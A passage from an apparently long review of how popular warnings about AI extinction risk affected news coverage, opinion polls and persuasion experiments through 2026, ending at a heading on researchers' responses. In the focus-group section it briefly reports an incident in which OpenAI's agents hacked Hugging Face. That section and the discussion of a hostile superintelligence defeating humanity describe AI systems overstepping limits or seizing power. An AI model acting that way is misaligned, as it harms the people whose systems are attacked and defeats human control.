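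On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. The insurance news site Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' leaders warning of the threat to humanity. If the argument succeeds, executives will have a legal reason to stop giving such warnings in public, even if they believe them.

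Six days later CAIS, which had once collected Amodei's signature, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Tegmark signed, as did the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and CAIS counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The Next Web reported that month that the signers included people who want AI development to go faster. Signers could therefore agree that Anthropic is unsafe while disagreeing about AI risk, so the total doesn't show support for either view of that risk.

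In another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Outsiders can estimate the cost of such a delay, unlike that of a signature. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, calculated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

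## News coverage and opinion polls

Most people have never read a book about AI risk, so they know the argument mainly from the news. Researchers have polled these people much more than they have studied what they read. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60 percent relied on surveys, and only 3.2 percent, about eight publications, analysed news media. The reviewers searched for work on public opinion, so they probably missed some studies of newspapers. They were also surprised to find almost no empirical research on attitudes to AGI, which most of the warnings are about.

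### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched the more than three million articles the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016 for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They found over 8,000 and paid three crowdworkers to label each one. The workers judged whether the paragraph was about AI, rated its attitude from pessimistic to optimistic, and marked any hopes and fears it expressed, such as better healthcare or humans losing control of AI.

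The share of articles that mentioned AI climbed steeply from late 2009. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But the share of AI articles that raised the fear of losing control was more than three times as large in the last years as in the 1980s. Fears about jobs also rose sharply.

The *Times* was writing about loss of control well before Bostrom's book. A 2009 article describes computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to it. Horvitz, a co-author of the study, had co-chaired the panel that held this debate, so he later measured coverage of an event he had helped to lead. The celebrity warnings appear only near the end of the period studied. A 2015 article explains what leads "people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking to worry", and "doomsday" is among the keywords most strongly associated with AI from 2010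 to 2015.

The trend in fears of losing control rests on few cases. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions in thirty years, so a handful of articles could change the figure for any one year. To avoid missing cases, they counted a fear as present if just one of the three workers had marked it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express the fear. They also defined loss of control with examples from films, Skynet and *Ex Machina*, so the count is little help in judging whether reporters explained Bostrom's actual argument. To check whether the newspaper reflected wider opinion, they ran an automatic classifier on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 and found a similar rise, though Reddit users are not typical of the public either.

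### What commentators argued against

In his review of *Superintelligence*, Brundage complained that numerous op-eds claimed to debunk Musk, Gates and others by pointing out how limited current AI was. His two examples are an article on the technology site Gigaom about why Musk was "right and wrong about AI" and a Business Insider list of seven reasons why Musk was wrong to believe that "Intelligent Robots Will One Day Kill Us All". Bostrom had never denied that current AI was limited. He argued that highly intelligent machines might be decades away, but that making them safe was hard enough to justify starting now.

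In his book, Bostrom had described what would probably follow if someone built a superintelligence. The second headline turned this into a celebrity's prediction about robots, and anyone who had used a phone's voice assistant in 2015 could see that robots were nowhere near killing everybody. Experts asked for comment sometimes gave the same answer. When Monmouth University published a poll on AI in 2015, it quoted one of its own computer scientists, Richard Scherl, who told worried people to remember the "huge gap" between existing machines and human-level intelligence. This was true and reassuring, but it was a reason to expect the danger later, and it became less reassuring as AI improved.

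Brundage didn't count articles, and he admired the book, so his review is evidence that the mistake about timing happened, but not of how common it was. Images of robots persisted much longer than that mistake. The *Daily Telegraph* had put Terminators beside Russell's off-the-record remark, and in 2023 the polling company YouGov illustrated its own report on fears of extinction with a photo credited to Tri-Star Pictures, the studio that released *Terminator 2*. The poll's answer option for AI was "robots/artificial intelligence", so respondents who chose it may have been thinking of a robot soldier, an agent with badly chosen goals, or both.

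### Coverage after ChatGPT

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) summarises several later studies. Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) scored newspaper headlines on an "AI anxiety index" and found that coverage and negative feeling both increased after ChatGPT launched. Moriniello and colleagues (2024) found that articles in the technology magazine *WIRED* had become more polarised, with both positive and negative language growing stronger. An analysis of British headlines from early 2023, cited in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, classed only 13 percent as about helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI.

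The press may have turned against AI, but comparing that 13 percent with the optimistic *New York Times* coverage of earlier decades does not show it, because the newspapers, countries and counting methods all differ. None of these figures isolates AI risk, either. A headline about students who cheat with ChatGPT, for example, is bad news about AI but has nothing to do with extinction.

Freethink's writer, who has studied technology coverage for two decades, criticizes reporters for quoting warnings of catastrophe without telling readers that many of them came from two overlapping groups, the rationalist community and effective altruism, or that a few rich donors such as Moskovitz and Tallinn had paid for much of the work. The writer also argues that reporters shouldn't treat the Future of Life Institute as a small non-profit, because it received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency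 in 2021. The article quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying in 2024 that ideas from the site had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies.

The journalists interviewed for the article gave different reasons for the alarming coverage. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, said that news is inherently negative, and that congratulating a company on its AI holds nobody to account. Matthew Hutson of the *New Yorker* said that people pay more attention to threats, and that AI, unlike social media, might act on its own. Karen Hao thought the long-term worries grew out of real present harms. Readers also encouraged alarming coverage. A *Guardian* writer reported that an article on worst-case scenarios for AI drew five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios.

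It is fair to ask reporters to say who funds a source, and doing so would take only a sentence. This matters most when a story presents a company's chief executive and a safety researcher as independent witnesses, although both may have got the idea from the same website. The charge is weaker as an explanation of the alarm. The article gives no count of how often news stories quoted members of the two groups, and editors who wanted to attract readers would have wanted frightening stories whoever supplied them. Some of the most prominent warnings of 2023 also came from Hinton and Bengio, who had made their names in AI research and belonged to neither group.

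### The same question before and after ChatGPT

Our World in Data notes that comparable opinion data on AI over a long period is rare. One of the few pairs of polls with identical wording on AI risk comes from Monmouth University (2023), which asked 1,005 American adults in April 2015 and 805 in January 2023 how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race".

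| Answer | April 2015 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Very worried | 16% | 25% |
| Somewhat worried | 28% | 30% |
| Not too worried | 28% | 28% |
| Not at all worried | 27% | 16% |

The share of people who were worried rose from 44 percent in 2015 to 55 percent in 2023. The margin of error was at least 3 points in 2015 and 5.7 points in 2023, or about 6.5 points for the difference, so the rise is unlikely to be chance. Worry grew about this outcome in particular, while opinion on more ordinary questions hardly moved. In both years about 42 percent expected AI to do more harm than good, and just over 70 percent thought that thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy.

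Warnings about extinction could explain that pattern, but the worry was about as common among people who had heard little or nothing about recent AI developments as among those who had heard a lot. Young adults were the least worried age group, at 46 percent, though their awareness of AI had grown the most. If news coverage had caused the rise, the people who followed it most closely should probably have been more worried than everyone else. Perhaps the coverage did make them more worried, but what they learned about AI's limits offset the increase.

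Even the first Monmouth poll came too late to show what people thought before the popular warnings. Monmouth conducted it in April 2015, nine months after *Superintelligence* came out and four months after Hawking's warning to the BBC. The warnings may well be why Monmouth asked the question.

The non-profit Sentience Institute's AIMS survey has a baseline closer to ChatGPT's release. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) compares responses from 1,232 American adults in late 2021 with those from 1,169 in April and May 2023. The share who agreed that AI may harm future generations rose from 69 to 75 percent, and the share who thought it may harm them personally rose from 51 to 59 percent. Most respondents therefore already thought AI might cause harm a year before ChatGPT. The questions don't specify the kind of harm, but the larger increase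 was for personal harm, which sounds more like a lost job or a scam than the end of humanity.

British polls go back further than AIMS and include a direct question about extinction. In YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023), 17 percent of Britons put robots or AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, up from 5 percent in 2016 and 7 percent in February 2022. Tegmark, Russell and Ord all published their books between the two earlier polls, a period in which the share rose two points. It rose another ten points over the next fifteen months, when ChatGPT, the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction came out.

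On another question in the same British series, YouGov found that support for government contingency plans against robots or AI had already risen before ChatGPT, from 27 percent in 2016 to 43 percent in January 2022. It reached 64 percent in 2023. Some of the early increase probably reflected a general interest in planning after the Covid-19 pandemic, since support for pandemic plans rose by 11 points over the same period and support for climate plans by 6. But the increase for AI was the largest of any threat on the list. Many Britons apparently came to see AI as worth preparing for well before they saw it as a likely cause of extinction.

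### Concern in the United States since 2023

The most frequent American series of polls starts with YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). On 3 April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would bring about "the end of the human race on Earth". It repeated the question with 1,989 adults that November, and most later samples were around 1,100. MarketingProfs reported the result for December 2024, YouGov (2025) the two for 2025, and YouGov (2026) the one for April 2026. The table lists these results with some of the writing and products that appeared in the months before each poll.

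| Poll | Very or somewhat concerned | Writing | AI products |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | The pause letter | ChatGPT, GPT-4 |
| November 2023 | 43% | The one-sentence statement | Voice and image features in ChatGPT |
| December 2024 | 36% | Leike's resignation post; *Machines of Loving Grace* | GPT-4o, o1 |
| March 2025 | 37% | None of the main works | DeepSeek's R1 |
| June 2025 | 43% | *AI 2027* | o3 |
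| April 2026 | 45% | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*; Amodei's and Shumer's essays | GPT-5 |

After three years of much better AI and much louder warnings, concern in April 2026 was back at its April 2023 level. The 2026 result may even slightly overstate concern because of the question's position in the survey. It was the last of three questions in 2023 but the thirtieth in 2026, after respondents had rated how concerned they were about ten possible effects of AI. YouGov picked the ten at random for each person from a list that included deepfakes, lost jobs and harmful weapons, and rating them could have made some respondents more worried.

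*AI 2027* is unlikely to have directly caused the rise in the spring of 2025. Six percent of American adults is about 16 million people, and the scenario had almost a million visitors from all countries in its first weeks. If it did contribute, it must have done so mainly through news stories and conversations. The rise is also only just larger than chance would explain, since each poll has a margin of error of about 4 points. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out between the last two polls, and the difference between them is too small to show any effect.

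Although the totals held steady, liberals have become more worried than conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (September 2026), the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Nothing in Bostrom's argument should appeal more to one side, so liberals may have become more hostile to AI companies in general and answered the extinction question accordingly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* topline report (2026) fits this guess. That summer, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and Democrats were also more opposed to new data centres near their homes.

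### Agreeing that it could happen and caring about it

Poll results on AI extinction risk depend heavily on the question asked. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 percent of the 1,770 Americans YouGov polled for Yahoo News in October 2025 thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In August 2025, when YouGov (2025) asked Americans to pick up to three likely causes of extinction, 16 percent picked AI and 55 percent picked nuclear war. The same people can hold both views, since someone could think AI might well end humanity but leave it out of their three picks because they consider nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid likelier.

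Agreeing with a statement someone else has written is weak evidence of belief. In an AIMS supplement from mid-2023, 48 percent agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction", but 57 percent agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems, which suggests that some people agreed with both. "Concern" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that extinction would be terrible or that it is probable. When YouGov asked in another survey about "a technology" without naming one, 41 percent were concerned that it would end the human race. That is close to the usual figure for AI, so part of the concern about AI may be general unease about technology.

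The research group Rethink Priorities (2024) describes an earlier survey in which it asked Americans to estimate the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1 percent, but the median was about 15 percent. Since many people gave very low numbers while half gave about 15 percent or more, a single figure for "the public's view" would not describe either group.

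The gap between believing AI is dangerous and treating it as a priority is clearest in a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, while 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction and didn't name AI, which leaves about 2 percent who did both, or roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about 5 percent named AI. The figures are rounded, so the comparison is rough, but expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to whether a voter named AI as a top issue.

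Jain and his colleagues think the danger stays theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives. The question also gave no date, and someone who expects extinction in three hundred years can reasonably care more about this year's rent. But many respondents probably hadn't connected the two answers. In the AIMS supplement, 72 percent agreed that AI safety is one of the most important issues in the world, yet when voters had to choose two issues, almost nobody chose AI.

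Coxon's thread appeared on 8 September 2026, and several polls followed within weeks. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), in the Express Tribune, reported that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appears to describe the same poll, which Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) attributed to Politico. People can see a moderate risk without being terrified, so these headlines exaggerated public opinion, much as earlier ones had exaggerated Bostrom's claims.

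At the end of the month, 73 percent of respondents in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival, though they worried more about humans using AI to harm others. Quinnipiac and YouGov asked different questions, so the large gap between this figure and YouGov's 45 percent from April doesn't measure the thread's effect. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that, despite such concerns, Americans wanted to slow AI's development without stopping it.

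### Why the dates don't identify a cause

GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, and the pause letter, which asked companies not to train anything more powerful, followed eight days later. There would have been no such letter without GPT-4, and far fewer reporters would have covered it without ChatGPT. A poll taken in April therefore measures the combined effect of the letter, its news coverage and the products.

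The years before ChatGPT partly separate the effect of popular writing from that of chatbots, because there was plenty of writing about AI risk but no chatbot that most people had tried. Britons' ranking of AI barely changed in those years, which is the best evidence here that the books alone did little to change national opinion. Monmouth's second poll came before the pause letter and the extinction statement, so neither can have caused the 11-point rise. ChatGPT, released two months before the poll, could have caused it, as could the previous eight years of books, films and improvements in voice assistants.

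Public opinion can also change without any new argument. Nuclear war was already the top answer in the British extinction poll in January 2022, at 43 percent. After Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, YouGov found that it had risen to 61 percent, while every other cause was practically unchanged. Decades of writing and films had already explained nuclear weapons to the public, and the invasion made people think of them.

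ChatGPT may have done the same for AI. Some people may have become worried only because they had heard Hawking's warning years earlier and then saw a machine write a good essay. Both causes were necessary for these people, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of their worry came from each.

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't also leaves cause and effect unclear. In the Annenberg survey, 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country over the next ten years, against 29 percent of heavy users. Using AI may make people less worried about it, but people who dislike AI also avoid using it. In the December 2024 poll, 36 percent of Americans were concerned about extinction from AI, compared with 49 percent of those who claimed to know a great deal about AI. Those people may have read the warnings, or may have started reading about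 AI because they were already worried.

Interviewing the same people repeatedly removes some of these differences. The Annenberg researchers interviewed 1,241 of their respondents both in early 2026 and in the summer. In the two full samples, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49 to 61 percent, while the share expecting AI to harm the country stayed at about 40 percent. Researchers could also ask a panel like this about extinction and record what each person had read and used between interviews, but they couldn't assign the reading as they could in an experiment.

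## Experiments on what reading about AI risk does to lay readers

In 2016 Scott Alexander asked visitors to his blog, Slate Star Codex, to read one of five essays, depending on the last digit of their date of birth, and to rate their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10. Four of the essays, as he explained in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, argued that the danger was real: Urban's "The AI Revolution", a draft of Alexander's own questions and answers about superintelligence, and essays by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen. The fifth, a long online essay by the physicist Sean Carroll, discussed whether we live in a simulation and served as a placebo because it made no argument about AI risk.

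Alexander assigned readers to the five groups by day of birth, which is unrelated to views on AI, so the groups should have started out alike. He removed the authors' names and the original page designs, and two-thirds of the readers had no idea who had written their essay. Seventy percent said they finished it, and another 22 percent read at least half. Average concern was about 0.5 points higher after reading than before. Readers of the AI essays ended up significantly more concerned than readers of Carroll's, while the differences among the four AI essays could be due to chance. Urban's jokes and Cantor's academic prose apparently worked about equally well. The gap between the AI essays and Carroll's would be a better measure of the arguments' effect than the half-point change from before to after reading.

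Alexander also asked about separate steps in the argument. Before reading anything, people thought it likely that human-level AI would become superintelligent within thirty years (7.3 out of 10) and that a hostile superintelligence would defeat humanity (6.8). They were most doubtful about a takeoff of less than a year, which rose from 4.8 to 5.2 after reading but remained the lowest of the five ratings.

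These readers were not typical of the public. Only about 2 percent had never heard of the debate, and 60 percent knew it at least fairly well. Among the thousand or so who knew only a little about it, concern rose by 0.8 points, which Alexander considered too close to 0.5 to count as a difference. The experiment included too few people entirely new to the argument to tell whether they would react much more strongly or give up after a paragraph.

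One commenter objected that participants could easily see which essays were meant to persuade them, and might have raised their scores out of politeness to a writer they liked. Alexander had partly guarded against this by asking only half the sample for a rating beforehand, so that the other half had no earlier number to raise. Both halves responded in the same way, but politeness can affect a first rating just as easily. The commenter suggested that someone "less beloved" repeat the experiment, which would be a better check.

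A month later about two-thirds of the effect remained, but only 2,347 of the 3,627 people who took the first survey answered the second. Dropout can't explain the original rise, which Alexander measured on a single day, but it could make the rise look more lasting than it was if people who lost interest in AI risk were less likely to answer the second survey. If all 1,280 missing people had gone back to their starting point, the lasting rise would be about 0.2 points instead of 0.3.

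The comments on Slate Star Codex also show how an essay can put off a reader who agrees with it. One commenter stopped reading Cantor's essay at the paperclip maximizer, where Cantor assumes that readers will expect a clever machine to recognize that making paperclips is a stupid goal. The commenter had grown up on science fiction, did not expect this, and felt patronized. Cantor replied that he had written for people who do expect it, and he thought they were the vast majority.

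### Small averages and committed readers

Half a point out of ten sounds too small to matter, but an average says little about the few readers at the top of the scale, who are the likeliest to become recruits. Take an example with invented numbers. Concern in some group follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.5, and anyone above 9.5 counts as committed. An essay then raises everyone's concern by 0.5:

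- Before: (9.5 − 5) ÷ 2.5 = 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, which leaves about 3.6 percent of readers above 9.5.
- After: (9.5 − 5.5) ÷ 2.5 = 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, which leaves about 5.5 percent.

About 190 more readers out of 10,000 are now committed, an increase of roughly half, although the average rose by only a tenth. The relative change is smaller near the middle, where the share above 5 goes from 50 to 58 percent. Because a bell curve thins out quickly at its edges, a small shift makes a large relative difference there.

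This assumes that everyone moves by the same amount. If the essay mainly persuades sceptics, the mean could still rise to 5.5 while the standard deviation shrinks to 2.2. The share above 9.5 would then be about 3.5 percent, slightly lower than at the start. Alexander's half-point rise could fit either pattern, but he mentioned readers whose concern rose by three points or more, so the change was not uniform.

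People can also accept the argument without being very concerned. A commenter who went through Alexander's data found four people who gave the highest possible certainty ratings that human-level AI would arrive this century, that a superintelligence would turn hostile and that it would win, but rated their concern at only 1 or 2.

### Short arguments and news items

Few people who come across the subject by accident will read anything as long as Urban's essay. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, from Katja Grace's research group AI Impacts, describes a rougher test with much shorter texts. The group asked about 570 Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, showed each one of eleven brief arguments, and asked again. In the main round of 500 participants, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it, and the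 rest did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it consisted only of the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, though it was also the third worst at raising their estimates. This suggests that their ratings of how compelling an argument is mean very little.

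An earlier, smaller round, in which AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, had the opposite result, with 21 people lowering their estimates and 7 raising them. Most of the popular books bring up objections only to answer them, so an experiment using an essay presented without counterarguments may overstate how much of the effect remains after readers have also heard a good critic.

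Studies without a placebo report larger effects. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to make the public aware of such risks, ran two of them. Otto (2023) describes the first in *Paper Summary*. In that study, 500 American and Dutch people each saw one of ten articles or videos, and their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. In April 2023 the Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, and average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale of 0 to 10. Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, which called for AI development to stop, raised the average extinction estimate by 11 percentage points, more than any other item.

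With 50 people per article, these comparisons are unreliable. The bigger problem is the lack of a control group that read something else. Everyone read a warning, so nobody can separate its effect from the effect of being asked the same question twice by researchers who seem to expect a higher number the second time.

The largest figures come from asking people whether they have changed their minds. In a pilot by Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, 79 percent said they were more concerned after about three minutes of reading. AI Impacts compared estimates from before and after reading and found that only 20 percent went up. The texts and questions differed, but some of Wilson's participants may have reported more concern just to acknowledge that they had read something alarming.

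### An evening with the book's author

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports an anonymous survey of the audience before and after a Harvard event on Soares's own book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin of the university's physics department, who put counterarguments to him. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. In both surveys, respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

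About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times. Of those, 29 chose a higher range of probabilities afterwards, 6 chose a lower one and 54 did not change. The mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The starting figure was so high because these people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of voters in a national poll in 2023.

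The people who had known only a little about the subject moved most. Nine of these 15 raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Alexander's less informed readers also moved slightly more than the others, so newcomers may be easier to persuade. But 15 is a tiny group, and Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event, when people who had just heard a persuasive argument might have underestimated how much they had known before.

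Soares spoke at the event and co-wrote both the book and the study, which had no comparison group. He and Kestin acknowledge that people may feel pressure to give a high number just after hearing a case for one. The survey is reasonable evidence that an author can make an interested audience somewhat more worried for an evening. It doesn't show how people who would never have attended might react to the same book.

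### The charge that extinction talk distracts from present harms

Many critics worry less that warnings of extinction will persuade people than that they will crowd out other concerns. Dihal had made this complaint about Russell's book, and it became much more common in 2023. The critics reason that attention is limited and that good stories take more than their share. In an interview for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a humanities scholar said that the "wonderful stories" in Tegmark's and Bostrom's books make the dangers of AGI very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make them the greatest risk. Shortly after the one-sentence statement on extinction, *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives"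 about existential risks are not constructive.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that if people took AI safety to cover only future catastrophes, research on present harms would automatically lose priority, and political debates on safety would exclude the experts who know most about those harms. AI companies could also talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further and calls the existential risk narrative an ideological distraction from surveillance and the concentration of power. On this view, people who fear an apocalypse come to accept today's harms as an unavoidable part of preventing it.

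Some critics add that the people who suffer this harm are not the ones who worry about extinction. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy countries try to minimize future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering" in the global South. It also reports that the British House of Lords considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

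The charge that warnings of extinction distract from AI's present harms is true only if the warnings attract attention, draw it away from those harms rather than from unrelated subjects, and
 lead to changes in laws and budgets. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such warnings affect individual readers. They ran three experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 people from Britain and the United States in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

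Participants in three groups each saw five headlines with short lead texts about extinction, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table gives the average effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines.

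| Rating | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

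Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, three effects in the table remained clearly significant: both increases in the capability for existential harm and the 0.18 increase in the capability for present harms. Distraction would have produced the opposite of that last effect. Perhaps any alarming news about AI makes it seem more capable of harm in general.

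The fall of 0.42 is the only result that supports the critics. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, so it is too large to ignore, but the third experiment did not reproduce it. The 95 percent confidence interval in that experiment, calculated from the published p-value, runs from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall of 0.42. The third experiment differed from the earlier one by including British participants and asking each person to rate only one statement of each kind, but it was larger and makes a substantial effect unlikely.

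Participants in every group also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones. A few headlines about extinction clearly did not make them forget about bias or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi measured responses straight after a brief exposure, so their results don't show whether years of such headlines could. Respondents could also give both extinction and bias the top score in the main ratings, whereas parliamentary committees and foundations have to divide limited time and money between them.

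Some people do weigh extinction risk against other problems when they have to explain their priorities. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 36 percent of the Americans who rejected the statement on extinction said that other problems mattered more. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, treats the experiments as evidence that individuals are not distracted from present risks, but leaves open what happens to agendas, funding and regulation. Hoes was almost as careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, though the title of the journal article makes a stronger claim.

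The little evidence about institutions is mixed. *Regulating AI* (2026) examined reports on AI by US state committees. Misinformation came up in 44 percent of them, and cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm in only 13 percent. None discussed AI that pursues its own goals, so extinction talk evidently did not dominate these committees. By contrast, the international summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 gave catastrophic risks a central place, and critics could fairly cite it as an example of their concern.

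Defenders of the warnings have two further replies to the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the charge into premises and questions its causal claims. In one version, talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT could have caused the investment first, and the investment could have caused the worry. The other reply is that present harms and extinction risk are connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present-day AI can make other catastrophes more likely or harder to handle, for example if misinformation slowed the response to an engineered pandemic. This gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about misinformation, though it wouldn't reassure a critic who thinks misinformation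 already matters enough on its own.

### Messages that might move people to act

Campaigners want to know what to say to get people to sign a petition or contact a representative. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* for the Seismic Foundation, which wants public pressure for AI regulation. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health.

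According to the abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked last or second-last for most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The method also guarantees that one theme comes last, even if every message works. The study had no control group and didn't measure what people believed or did afterwards, so it can't show whether the extinction messages failed or merely did less well than the others.

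The main weakness is that three sentences had to represent each theme, and more respondents would not have fixed that. One line about an AI therapist who made someone doubt what was real lowered the average for the whole mental health theme, and one poorly received sentence about extinction could have done the same for that theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well even though they also concern mass death, so people may object less to the scale of the disaster than to the lack of a familiar way for it to happen.

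The researchers' explanation is that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and respond best to dangers they can relate to their own lives. They admit nobody has tested these mechanisms for AI. In Jain's June 2026 poll, many voters expected extinction but hardly any made AI a priority. This fits the view that fear of extinction from AI seldom leads to action, whatever the reason.

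Trippenbach and colleagues believe that AI could cause human extinction. They hope that anger about AI's effects on jobs and children will lead to safety tests, audits and liability rules that also reduce the risk of extinction, but they concede that such a campaign might achieve nothing beyond age limits for chatbots. Their advocacy matters when weighing the evidence because they were recommending a strategy, argued on psychological grounds that extinction messages fail, and wrote the extinction messages used in the test.

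Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which participants reacted to scripts about AI. The July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced these warnings with a real incident, the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

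The comparison was not controlled, because Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. It added a passage admitting how much the danger sounded like Hollywood, and participants responded with references to *Terminator* and *2001*. But the weak response to famous names matches the results from AI Impacts, where an appeal to expert opinion was the least effective argument at raising people's estimates of the risk. That argument included a 5 percent chance of extinction, which was lower than many participants' own estimates and may have pulled them down. Engagious also found in July that people supported six regulations whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so a campaign for those rules may not need to convince anyone about extinction.

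Trippenbach and colleagues remark in a footnote that people who already work on AI safety will find the paper's conclusion counterintuitive, because "the early warnings of mortal danger" moved them to act. They take this as a sign that such people are unusual. If so, a message that ranks last with the general public could still be the best one for recruiting a few hundred researchers, and a test that scores messages by average appeal would not show this.

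## How machine learning researchers responded to the arguments

Most readers of Urban or Bostrom could not have done the research those writers wanted, which required specialists in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data instead of following programmers' rules. These specialists knew how often current systems failed, and their careers depended on their peers' opinion of them. A text that worried a general reader could easily seem naive to them.

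### Gates's interviews with 97 researchers

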